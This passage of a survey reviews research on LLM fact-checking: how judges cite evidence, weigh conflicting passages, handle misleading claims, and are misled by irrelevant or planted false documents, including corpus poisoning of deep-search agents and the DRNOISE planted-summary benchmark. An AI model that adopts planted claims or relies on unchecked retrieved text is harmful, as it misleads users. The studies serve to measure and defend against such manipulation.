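| Llama 3.1 8B, basic 5W1H | 69 / 60 | 56 / 56 | 69 / 66 | 51 / 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, re-scored | 75 / 63 | 57 / 55 | 71 / 67 | 54 / 68 |
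| Gemma 2 9B, direct | 89 / 50 | 76 / 40 | 75 / 45 | 62 / 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, basic 5W1H | 61 / 51 | 69 / 41 | 66 / 59 | 66 / 55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, re-scored | 79 / 59 | 78 / 45 | 70 / 56 | 67 / 50 |

Basic 5W1H was less accurate than direct prompting in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 28 points, and re-scoring recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The fixed slots seem to be the cause, because splitting each claim into as many facts as it contained never lowered accuracy by more than about seven points. Direct prompting was still the most accurate method in eight comparisons, but re-scoring had a higher WSP than direct prompting in 11.

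On held-out claims, the final rule raised WSP in 10 of the 12 comparisons and accuracy in nine, though only three of the accuracy gains were statistically significant. Some of the WSP gain occurs because the rule uses the same entailment model that computes WSP. With a separately trained checker, the gain for Qwen3-4B on 5PILS fell from 22 points to about 15.

The WSP figures also make direct prompting look worse than it was. On FEVER and SciFact, the only evidence is the gold sentence, so a "supported" verdict is justified when the gold label is also "supported". Dey and Collomosse used this to test their measure:

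| Method | "Supported" verdicts that were justified | Justified verdicts that passed the entailment test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 88% | 59% |
| Re-scored | 76% | 79% |

A pass was reliable, since 98% of the verdicts that passed were justified. But the test failed many sound verdicts, and it failed more of them under direct prompting. Direct prompting therefore had a lower WSP on these datasets even though more of its "supported" verdicts were justified. One possible reason is that the models cited only part of the sentence. (The direct sample leaves out Llama verdicts with no usable citation, which may flatter it a little.)

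No comparable human labels exist for 5PILS and DP. Gemini 2.5 Flash audited a small sample of Qwen3-4B's warrants and rated slightly under half adequate on each dataset. But its input included only the claim and the cited text, so the audit could not show whether the documents contained the rest of the evidence.

### Evidence the model read but did not quote

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates missing evidence from incomplete quotation. Fourteen models answered 222 synthetic questions using sections from four clinical guidelines. For each question, all the models received the same sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim.

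A program checked the wording of the quotations, and deepseek-v4-flash judged whether they fully supported each claim. If a claim contained a detail that its quotations lacked, deepseek-v4-flash then looked for that detail in the sections the model had read. The figures are shares of all the claims each model made:

| Model | Had a verbatim quotation | Quotations fully supported the claim | Supported after adding unquoted text |
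|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, claude-opus-5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. The model's quotations supported 401 claims only partly or not at all, in 347 cases because the claim added a detail like this. For 316 of the 347, the judge found the missing detail in text the model had read but not quoted.

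Most of the other shortfalls were overstatements, such as turning "should" into "must" or extending advice for diabetic patients to everyone. The team did not look for further evidence in those cases.

Claude-opus-5 wrote longer claims than gpt-5.4, so its quotations had more to support, but it also did worse on claims of similar length. Its quotations fully supported about 43% of its claims in two repeat runs. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and both agreed closely with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

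Evidence would probably be absent more often in fact-checking, because a fact-checker has to check claims that someone else wrote, while the clinical models wrote their own claims from the text in front of them. Still, before it acts, a system should find out whether the evidence is absent or the judge just didn't quote it. If the judge read the fact but didn't quote it, the system can ask for another quotation and has no reason to search again or reject the verdict. Most models also gave better support when the prompt explicitly told them to quote evidence for every point.

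### How CoVer weighs conflicting passages

When passages disagree, a system also has to decide how much each one should count. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, describe a system that does this with GPT-4o. CoVer first puts the evidence into a common format that keeps details such as the source. GPT-4o then marks each passage as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and gives it four scores from 0 to 1:

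- **Directness:** does it address the claim's central point?
- **Alignment:** do the entity, time, place and numbers match?
- **Reliability:** how trustworthy is the source?
- **Informativeness:** does it contain facts, or only a headline or a repeated rumour?

The average of the four is the passage's quality. CoVer adds up the quality of the supporting passages and the refuting passages separately, then chooses the side with the larger total. If the totals are equal, it chooses "refuted".

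Because CoVer adds the scores, several weak passages can outweigh a strong one. Suppose three blogs repeat the rumour that Acme is moving to Belgium, and GPT-4o marks them as supporting the claim. If each blog scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, its quality is 0.5, and the three total 1.5. A company statement denying the move might score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, for a quality of 0.85, so the blogs would outweigh the denial.

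Two later checks can correct this. CoVer discards low-quality passages and uses GPT-4o to judge whether those left on the winning side entail the claim, contradict it or are insufficient. If GPT-4o judges that they entail it, it checks the supporting passages again and rejects any that merely quote a claim or rumour, introduce a fact-check, concern a different entity, time or scope, or are only related to the subject. CoVer returns "supported" only if the evidence passes both checks, and "refuted" otherwise.

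To see what each part contributes, the team removed them one at a time. ContraNote is their new dataset, built from Community Notes, the system in which users of X add context to posts. Its Conflict task asks whether a post is supported or refuted when the notes disagree, and its Prioritization task asks which note should take priority. ECON contains questions with conflicting evidence. The figures are accuracies:

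| Version | FEVER | ECON | ContraNote Conflict | ContraNote Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.4% | 77.5% | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| No common format | 82.4% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 76.9% |
| No scoring and weighing | 88.5% | 77.5% | 69.0% | 42.5% |
| No final check | 88.5% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 68.5% |

CoVer scored five points higher on FEVER and 20 points higher on Prioritization with its final check than without it, but it is unclear how much of this gain came from the check rejecting false support. As described, the check can only change "supported" to "refuted", so removing it should not lower the share of supported claims that CoVer recognises. That share nevertheless fell from 91.6% to 86.5% on FEVER and from 100% to 64.9% on Prioritization, so something else must have changed between the two versions.

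The effect of scoring and weighing on Prioritization is also hard to interpret. Accuracy was 42.5% without that part but 49.7% with all three parts removed, so some of the drop in accuracy seems to come from running the other two parts without it.

### When unproven becomes refuted

CoVer has no "not enough information" (NEI) verdict. If every passage is irrelevant, both totals are zero, and the tie produces "refuted". The same can happen when the evidence is incomplete. The claim that Acme's founder was born in France is true, but if the packet shows only that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, the best answer at the next check is "insufficient", which CoVer also turns into "refuted".

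The team treats insufficient evidence as refutation because, under the Community Notes labels, neither insufficient nor contradictory evidence suggests that a post is supported. This makes sense if the system only has to decide which posts to endorse, but it is much riskier if a refuted verdict puts a warning on a post. Readers also can't tell from the verdict whether to look for more evidence or disbelieve the claim. GPT-4o already answers "insufficient" in these cases, so CoVer could report "not enough information" (NEI) without another model call.

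On ContraNote Conflict, CoVer correctly labelled only 31.4% of supported posts, while Confact, an earlier method that considers the background of each source, correctly labelled 65.7%. The published percentages fit a test sample with 35 supported posts, of which CoVer labelled 11 correctly and Confact 23. CoVer still had the higher accuracy (86.0% against 82.8%) because about 81% of the posts are refuted, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its macro-F1 was lower (68.0% against 73.4%).

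Confact used the same two labels, so having only two labels can't be the whole explanation. CoVer's strict checks and its bias toward "refuted" probably contribute. None of these tests measures how well CoVer handles NEI claims, because the team removed those claims from FEVER as well. A small trial added the label "partially supported" and reached 80.6% accuracy, but it still did not distinguish unproven parts of a claim from refuted ones.

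### True but misleading

Checking for entailment doesn't solve the problem of omitted context. Suppose a politician claims to have cut the national debt by 15%. During the politician's term, the debt rose from 100 to 120 and then fell by 15% to 102. The claim is true of the cut, but the debt ended the term 2% higher than it began. Official figures for the cut alone entail the claim, but they omit the earlier rise and so support a misleading impression.

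*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of logical proof, because a claim can follow from its premises while readers infer more than those premises support. Dey and Collomosse don't solve the problem either, but they have a separate error category for text that seems to support a claim only when read without its context.

PolitiFact's rating scale has labels for these cases. Shukla and colleagues report that "half true" covers partially accurate statements that leave out important details or take things out of context, and "mostly false" covers statements that contain some truth but ignore critical facts. Their PolitiFact data has more half-true claims (3,591) than fully true ones (2,454). A system that must choose between supported and refuted cannot make these distinctions.

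Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a dataset of about 15,000 political claims to study such omissions. Their method, TRACER, infers what a claim implies and estimates whether the facts the claim leaves out would change that conclusion. Adding TRACER to existing systems raised F1 on half-true claims by up to 16 points, but the method assumes the system already has the gold evidence, including the omitted facts.

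*Debating the Unspoken* tests the harder case, where the system must work from retrieved passages. One model argues for the claim, another looks for weak or missing context, and a third gives the verdict. These are the F1 scores on half-true claims with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Full evidence | 20 retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.1% | 41.5% |
| Debate | 61.1% | 56.5% |

The debate helped in both cases, but its F1 on AVeriTeC's conflicting evidence/cherry-picking label was only 23.8%. The debaters all read the same passages and cannot search for more. If those passages don't mention the earlier rise in debt, a debater may suspect that something is missing but cannot show what it is.

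### "Is it supported?" and "Is it correct?"

The search tool can also leave out context. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. The archive had 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the tool returned only 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)". An assistant that reads this may conclude that only 20 exist, and nothing in the text would show a judge that this is wrong.

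Jeffries took 46 false answers that assistants had written after reading incomplete output of this kind. Two models from other companies then judged each answer under four conditions: Jeffries varied the question and whether the judges also received the missing facts. The table shows how often the judges accepted the false answers:

| Question | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
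| Is it supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is it correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking judges about correctness instead of support made no real difference when they had only the tool's output, but it made a large difference once they had the missing facts. A judge asked about support could reasonably compare the answer with the tool's output and ignore the extra facts, while a judge asked about correctness had to consider them. All 46 answers were false, so the test doesn't show how many true answers a judge would reject when asked the stricter question.

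A working fact-checker usually has nobody to supply the missing facts, but its search tool can report its own limits. In another test, Jeffries kept a set of false answers fixed and changed only the wording of the tool's output. The clearer versions disclosed unsearched text, cut-off result lists or estimated page numbers, and some included instructions on how the model should treat these limits. The judges were asked only whether the output supported the answers, yet with the clearer wording they went from accepting the false answers in all 90 trials to rejecting them in all 90.

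Clearer labels did much less to prevent confusion between document numbers and scan numbers. Almost every document number in the archive was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item. When answers presented a document number as a scan number, the judges accepted 18 of 30 with the original wording and still accepted 14 after the tool labelled the numbers as document numbers. Jeffries recommends that the software reject a document number wherever it needs a scan number.

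## What happens when irrelevant or false passages enter the evidence?

A model can reach the wrong verdict even when the evidence contains every fact it needs, because searches also return irrelevant and false passages. Irrelevant passages are easier to study because researchers can keep the gold evidence in the prompt, add irrelevant passages around it, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Burying the evidence

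In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 on claims from HoVer, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER. For each claim, they joined the gold evidence into one block and padded the prompt with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas until it reached about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They placed the block at 11 different positions, from the start of the prompt to the end. The models had to answer whether each claim was supported or refuted.

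These are the FEVEROUS results for four of the models. Each range runs from the worst prompt length to the best.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no padding | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 76% | 56–70% | 46–53% | 55–67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |
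| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% | 79–82% |

Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the evidence in the middle of the prompt than with no evidence, at every length. The two larger models did much better, though even the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 11 points at one length. Longer prompts generally lowered accuracy, but not steadily. Both Qwen 3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000, which is hard to explain.

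The losses were larger on ClimateFEVER. With the evidence four-fifths of the way through the prompt, all five models scored below their claim-only baselines even at their best prompt length, and two of the small Qwen models fell to 33% at their worst. A model that gave every claim the rarer of the two labels would score a little over 25%, so these two may have given most claims the same label when they failed to use the evidence. The models could not answer NEI.

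On-topic passages from a real search could reduce accuracy more than an article about llamas, which is easy to recognise as irrelevant. But the longest prompts here are much longer than many evidence packets. Pavlíček and colleagues, for example, set a limit of 16,000 characters, or roughly 4,000 tokens.

More text can also help. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested models on false scientific claims, and GPT-5 did best when it read the full studies. Qwen3-32B did best with selected passages, but the difference was small. It recognised 77% of the claims as incorrect with selected passages and 73% with full studies.

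### Reddit posts as evidence

Passages from a real search are harder to dismiss. *Worse than Zero-shot?* introduced RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024 and 16,331 documents from Reddit. About half of the claims are true. The team used GPT-4 to turn each claim into search keywords, then collected posts from the top ten Google results on Reddit.

The team labelled each post by asking GPT-4 whether it agreed with the claim, based on that post alone. The post counted as supporting if the answer matched PolitiFact's verdict, even when the post helped to refute a false claim, and as misleading if the answer contradicted the verdict. If the post gave no reason to decide either way, it counted as unrelated. This produced 2,685 supporting, 1,812 misleading and 11,834 unrelated posts.

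The team then tested eight models released between 2023 and April 2025. Each had to answer true or false, and the prompt warned that the context might be irrelevant or incorrect. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the second and third columns, an embedding search chose posts from the whole collection. For the last two, the model received posts already linked to the claim.

| Model | Claim only | Top post | Top five posts | All linked posts | Misleading posts only |
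|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 33.4 |

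Every model was most accurate with no posts. Adding one retrieved post lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on average, and adding five lowered it by 4.6, although o4-mini's accuracy fell by less than one point, which could easily be chance. Retrieving five posts instead of one raised the share of claims with at least one misleading post from 21% to 45%, yet four of the eight models were more accurate with five posts than with one. With only misleading posts, average accuracy was 28.5 points below the claim-only baseline, and no model reached the 50% expected from guessing.

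Some of the mistakes are crude. One model treated a user's complaint, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as confirmation of a tax rise. Another used a post about a $300 million cost to support a claim about $300 billion.

### Did the labels guarantee the result?

They largely did for the last column. The team chose those posts because GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict when it relied on them, so other models that read them similarly were likely to reach it too.

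The team argues that the labels are not peculiar to GPT-4. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash relabelled a sample, their agreement with GPT-4 on supporting and misleading posts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 and 0.65. GPT-4o, the tested model closest to GPT-4, also did better on misleading posts than any other model. But we would expect this agreement if many of the posts really do favour the wrong verdict. A judge that follows such a post has read it correctly, like a judge whose packet holds only the false blog post about the birthplace of Acme's founder.

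The size of the drop is also uncertain. The baseline covers all 2,648 claims, while the percentages in the last column are consistent with 1,812 trials, one for each misleading post. Only 788 claims have a misleading post, and these may be harder to judge even without evidence.

The columns for searched posts avoid the circularity because the search did not use the labels. They show a loss for every model, usually of only a few points. The posts all came from Reddit, and a collection without official statistics or news reports can't show that retrieval hurts political fact-checking in general. However, Usmanova and colleagues also found cases, such as ClimateCheck, where retrieved passages lowered measured accuracy.

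Unrelated posts may cause much of the drop in accuracy in the column for all linked posts. If each trial used one post, as the task description suggests, nearly three-quarters of the trials used an unrelated one. In that case, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at least as accurate with supporting posts as its 74.5% baseline, its accuracy with unrelated posts must have been about 50% or lower. A model that answered "false" whenever a post didn't support the claim would also score about 50% on these trials, since half the claims are true.

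The only direct figure for unrelated posts is Llama 3's accuracy of 50.2%, which is inconsistent with its reported average of 61.1% over all linked posts. If the 50.2% were correct, that average could be at most about 57%, even with perfect accuracy on supporting posts.

### Corrective RAG and four human readers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model is given retrieved text. Corrective RAG, a 2024 method, tries to detect bad search results before the model answers. A small model rates how relevant each retrieved document is. When its confidence is low, the program searches the web and combines the results with the original documents.

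On RAGuard, a Llama 2 system with Corrective RAG got 37.2% of claims right, compared with 50.6% for Llama 2 with no documents. Its web search ran in 70.1% of cases, but general sources such as Wikipedia seldom settled these political claims, so the search often gave the model more unhelpful text to read. The method also checks only whether documents are relevant, so it can leave in a misleading post that is highly relevant to the claim.

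It is unclear how much harm the correction itself did, because the team did not report Llama 2's accuracy with the same posts but no correction. They also counted any reply outside the permitted answers as wrong, which may partly explain why the score was so far below 50%.

For comparison, four people judged 64 claims, first from memory and then after reading one post per claim. Two were PhD-level experts in adjacent fields, and two knew only the basics of politics. The non-experts improved after reading the posts and the experts stayed about as accurate, while the models got worse.

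The non-experts could have improved without resisting misleading posts. The sample had 36 supporting posts, 20 misleading ones and eight unrelated ones. Someone who knew nothing about the claims, agreed with every post that took a side and guessed on the rest would get about 40 of the 64 claims right, or 62.5%, compared with 50% from guessing alone. A model that started at 70% would score lower if it did the same. The experts are a better comparison because they started high and stayed there, but there were only two of them. They also reread claims they had already judged, which may have made them less likely to change a correct answer.

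### One false summary among true records

Unlike RAGuard, the benchmark *DRNOISE* (July 2026) guarantees that the truth is somewhere in the collection. Its 100 tasks are questions about invented records. The agent can search up to 100 times and sees excerpts from five documents each time.

In one question, the agent must identify the supplier whose safety certificate was valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three March deliveries all arrived on schedule. No true document states the answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate expiry dates and delivery times, which together identify Brindle Components. A second chain of records, based on payment accounts and gate logs, leads to the same supplier.

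The clean version of the task contains both chains among many background documents. The noisy version keeps all the true records and adds one short trade-magazine review, which names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions.

The benchmark reports accuracy and conditional deference. Conditional deference is how often the agent gives the planted false answer in the noisy version of a task, counting only tasks it got right in the clean version. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent got 81 tasks right in the clean version. With the false summary added, it gave the planted answer on 68 of them, a conditional deference of 84%. Of the other 13, it got 12 right and made a different error on one.

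The figures below are averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost only 7.3 points because it had few correct answers to begin with. The problem also appeared with another agent program and another search method. GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22% in the research agent MiroFlow. With BM25 in place of embedding search, it solved only 23 clean tasks and gave the planted answer on the noisy versions of all 23.

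In these tasks an agent answers a question, whereas a fact-checker gives a verdict on a claim. Given the claim that Orison Fabrication met both conditions, a fact-checker would know from the start which supplier to investigate, which might help. But the claim would match the false review more closely than it would any delivery log, so a search might rank the review first. A fact-checker could also report that the evidence conflicts, while a DRNOISE agent has to give one answer.

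The benchmark is also deliberately harsh in that models must work out the true answer, while the false one is stated outright. When the team replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy in the noisy version rose from 12% to 63%.

### Stopping before the refutation

An agent can adopt the false answer because it never finds the record that refutes it, or because it finds that record and doesn't use it. DRNOISE separates the two with a formula:

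d = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

Here d is the probability that the agent gives the planted answer, and r is the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops searching. This r is different from the share of complete packets in the earlier identity. The agent gives the planted answer with probability δ₀ when it has found no refutation and δ₁ when it has found one.

Suppose r = 0.4, δ₀ = 0.95 and δ₁ = 0.25. Then d = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.67. If the agent searched more thoroughly and r rose to 0.8, d would fall to 0.39. If the agent instead learned never to ignore a refutation, so that δ₁ = 0, d would fall only to 0.57, because the agent would still stop searching too early in most cases.

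The paper also proves that an agent can be perfect in the clean version and unreliable in the noisy one. Suppose refuting the summary takes four more searches, and the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each one. It completes all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and gives the false answer the other 59% of the time. Without the summary, the same agent has no ready answer to give, so it keeps searching and gets the task right. Allowing more searches would not help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit.

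The proof shows only that such an agent is possible, not that GPT-5.4 works this way, but GPT-5.4's searches fit the pattern. When the false summary was present, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks in which it retrieved a complete chain fell from 45% to 16%. It retrieved at least one true record in all 100 noisy tasks.

Early stopping can't explain every failure. In one task, the agent retrieved a record showing that a shipment from Rook Machining was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. That ruled out Rook, and the other records identified the right supplier. The agent ran nine searches in all and retrieved the late-delivery record twice, but still answered Rook Machining. The team picked this case and two others as illustrations, so the three cases don't show how common each kind of failure is.

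### Instructions to verify

The team then changed the prompt or the evidence to see how much accuracy GPT-5.4 could recover with the false summary present:

| Change | Correct out of 100 | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84% |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 20% |
| Requirement to cite two records | 64 | 21% |
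| All the task's records supplied, no searching | 91 | 8% |

The general instruction, to confirm the answer and not stop at the first plausible one, helped a little. The next two instructions helped much more, but they also included a warning that high-level summaries could be wrong, which nearly describes the trap. A fact-checking system can't have advance information about what form a false passage will take. The rule could even make results worse if the summary were right and the records were incomplete.

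The last row shows that GPT-5.4 could usually reconcile the records once it had them all. Without the false summary, it got all 100 tasks right in this setting. The counts also imply that it solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had previously switched to the false answer. But supplying the records changes more than the stopping point, because the agent also no longer has to think of queries and gets whole documents instead of excerpts.

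Presenting the false answer as coming from a less credible source reduced conditional deference, but the rate was still 54% when the team presented it as an anonymous forum post. When they presented it as an official audit report, the rate was 83%, about the same as for the trade review.

### Longer reports and newer models

An agent that writes a long research report has more opportunities to notice a false document, but it may still adopt the document's conclusion. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave such agents 100 research tasks and added documents that argued for a false conclusion. They tested two open-source agent programs, each with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The agents never reached the false conclusion without a false document, but they reached it in 54.7% of reports on average with one. Adding up to four more raised that figure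 by at most about six percentage points.

The false document's rank in the search results hardly mattered, but its timing mattered much more. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document was present from the start, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the report. When the document was present early, later research may have given the agents a chance to displace it.

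All three models had recognised each of these documents as misleading when asked to verify it directly. An agent may therefore still rely on a false passage it could have spotted, if it doesn't check the passage while researching. A prompt to verify important claims reduced adoption in one of the agent programs from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report instead reduced it to 20–58%. For Intern-S1-Pro, combining the two defences worked slightly worse than either one alone, perhaps because the second agent searched the same contaminated collection.

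People also plant false pages on purpose to influence AI systems, a practice known as corpus poisoning, and Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested how ten models handled the results in September. The task was to recommend products, some of which did not exist. The table shows how often three of the newer models recommended a fictional product after seeing it in the search results, first with a standard prompt and then with one that urged caution:

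| Model | Bare false claim | False claim with apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% → 17% | 52% → 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% → 33% | 47% → 43% |
| Kimi-K3 | 38% → 11% | 36% → 19% |

Each percentage rests on only about 60 queries, so small differences mean little. Across all ten models, the cautious prompt raised how often agents obtained independent evidence about the product from about 2% to 17%. They obtained it equally often whether or not the false claim seemed corroborated, but they recommended the product more often when it did. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped both models tested this way. With the standard prompt, Kimi-K3's rate fell from 48% to 38% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50% to 34%.

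Recommending a product is a looser task than judging a claim, and "worth considering" counted as a recommendation. These rates therefore don't predict how often the same models would return a wrong verdict, but they make it unlikely that the problem seen in RAGuard has disappeared in newer models.

### Comparing sources that disagree

A system that searches several sources can at least detect when they disagree. CoVer gives each conflicting passage a quality score. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) instead compare whole sources, namely Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google.

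The system first has a model write a negated version of the claim, then searches each of three sources for both versions to find opposing evidence that the original wording would miss. It removes duplicates, keeps the sentences most similar to the claim, and merges the results from all the sources for the judge. It also runs the judge on each source separately to see whether the verdicts agree and how confident the judge is in each.

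Biswas and Uzuner tested five models from 2024 on SciFact, AVeriTeC, PubHealth (a set of health claims) and LIAR (a set of political claims from PolitiFact). Searching for the negated claim usually raised accuracy a little. With Llama 3.3 70B and Google, for example, accuracy on SciFact rose from 55.0% to 60.7%. But some of the negations don't contradict the original claim. For the claim that 5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight, the model wrote that 95% is not due to low birth weight, which restates the claim. Some of the gain may therefore come from searching with two different wordings.

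Compared with using Google alone, merging the sources raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 44.4% to 57.4%, but lowered the accuracy of all five models on LIAR, by about 10 points on average. PubMed has little information on most political claims, so its sentences probably added irrelevant text. Google may also have had an unfair advantage on LIAR, because the search wasn't restricted to pages older than the claim and could have returned PolitiFact's own articles.

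The paper's comparison for SciFact also overstates the benefit of merging, because it uses single-source scores from before the negated search was added. When both the merged and single-source results use the negated search, merged evidence beats the best single source in only eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Biswas and Uzuner measure disagreement by comparing the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to its chosen verdict across sources. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, for example, give values of about −0.11, −0.11 and −0.69, and the spread indicates uncertainty. The judge was generally more confident when all three sources led to the same verdict.

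The spread can miss the most serious disagreements, however. If the judge gives "supported" a probability of 0.9 using evidence from PubMed and gives "refuted" the same probability using evidence from Google, the spread is zero. A system would also have to compare the verdicts. Even then, disagreement is a useful warning sign only if verdicts are more often correct when the sources agree. Biswas and Uzuner measured the judge's confidence in those cases, but not its accuracy.

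## How does an early mistake spread through a single pass?

Because a single pass never returns to an earlier stage, one mistake can cause others even if every later stage works well. Fact-checking research offers good examples of this error propagation but few measurements of it. Most of the measurements come from research on question answering.

### The wrong question and the wrong person

A mistake can enter as soon as the system reads the claim. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a fact-checker that splits each claim into simple parts before it searches. In the paper's example, "Earth is a blue, flat star" becomes "Earth is blue", "Earth is a star" and "Earth is round", but the last part should be "Earth is flat". This is presumably a slip in the paper, but a model could easily make the same one. The system would then look for evidence that Earth is round, find plenty,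 and mark that part as true. A better search engine wouldn't help, because it would only find better evidence for the wrong statement.

A system can also read the claim correctly and then identify the wrong person or thing. *THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with the question "Which university did the author of *The Hobbit* attend?"

1. The system asks who wrote *The Hobbit*. The search returns a page about the film director Peter Jackson, and the system takes Jackson to be the author.
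2. It asks which university Peter Jackson attended. The search returns biographies of Jackson, and the system takes an answer from them.
3. It gives that answer to the original question.

Taken alone, the second step is sound, since the biographies may well support an answer about Jackson. A checker that compares each answer only with the passages for that step could approve it. But the question is about J. R. R. Tolkien, and no later step leads back to him. A fact-checker that made the same mistake with the true claim "The author of *The Hobbit* studied at Oxford" would search for Jackson's education and probably return NEI or refuted.

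This example is made up, but Ling and colleagues measured how often reasoning steps didn't match the correct breakdown of Musique questions. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the share of mismatched steps rose from 6.7% for two-step questions to 29.2% for four-step ones. Longer questions may simply be harder to break down. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, so the rates may be out of date.

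A separate measure counts the steps where the retrieved passages don't mention the person or thing the system's question is about. It would miss the *Hobbit* mistake, because the passages mention *The Hobbit* in the first step and Peter Jackson in the second.

Dey and Collomosse found that their re-scoring method didn't correct errors that arose when the extraction step failed to select a sentence about the right person. A later check can keep, withdraw or restore a verdict, but it can't add the missing sentence. The method was better at catching cases where the system had selected the right sentences but combined them badly.

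### When a conclusion becomes a premise

A model can also build on its own unsupported statements. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, and tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 for it with 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always answered yes or no before giving reasons. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The multiplication is wrong, and when the team asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no.

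ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false reasons when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so most of these errors didn't come from missing knowledge. The models gave an answer first and then produced reasons to match it. The correct reply to the checking questions was usually no, so a general tendency to answer no could have raised these percentages. But that tendency can't explain the original mistakes on the senator and flight questions, where the models wrongly answered yes.

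Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced error rates to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a false statement of the same kind. A fact-checking prompt should therefore ask for the reasons before the verdict, although a false statement early in the reasoning can still affect what follows.

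Later studies found the same pattern in longer tasks. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, chained four copies of GPT-4o mini to write financial reports and altered 346 figures after the first stage. In their example, the figure for a company's costs changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The next copy calculates a growth rate from the false figure, another explains the growth, and the last approves the report. GPT-4o, which had no access to the sources, flagged 72.0% of the false figures at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last.

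*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) looked for errors that later errors depended on. In the research agents from Google and OpenAI, it found more than 57% of such errors in the first third of the work. Somewhat more than a third would be expected there, because an early error has more later steps to affect.

The closest result on incomplete evidence comes from medicine. *MedBench v5* (2026) tests clinical models with evidence withheld or delayed. The missing or late evidence had little effect on how often the models first made unsupported claims, and mainly made them more likely to keep those claims and reuse them in later reasoning.

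### When every step has to be right

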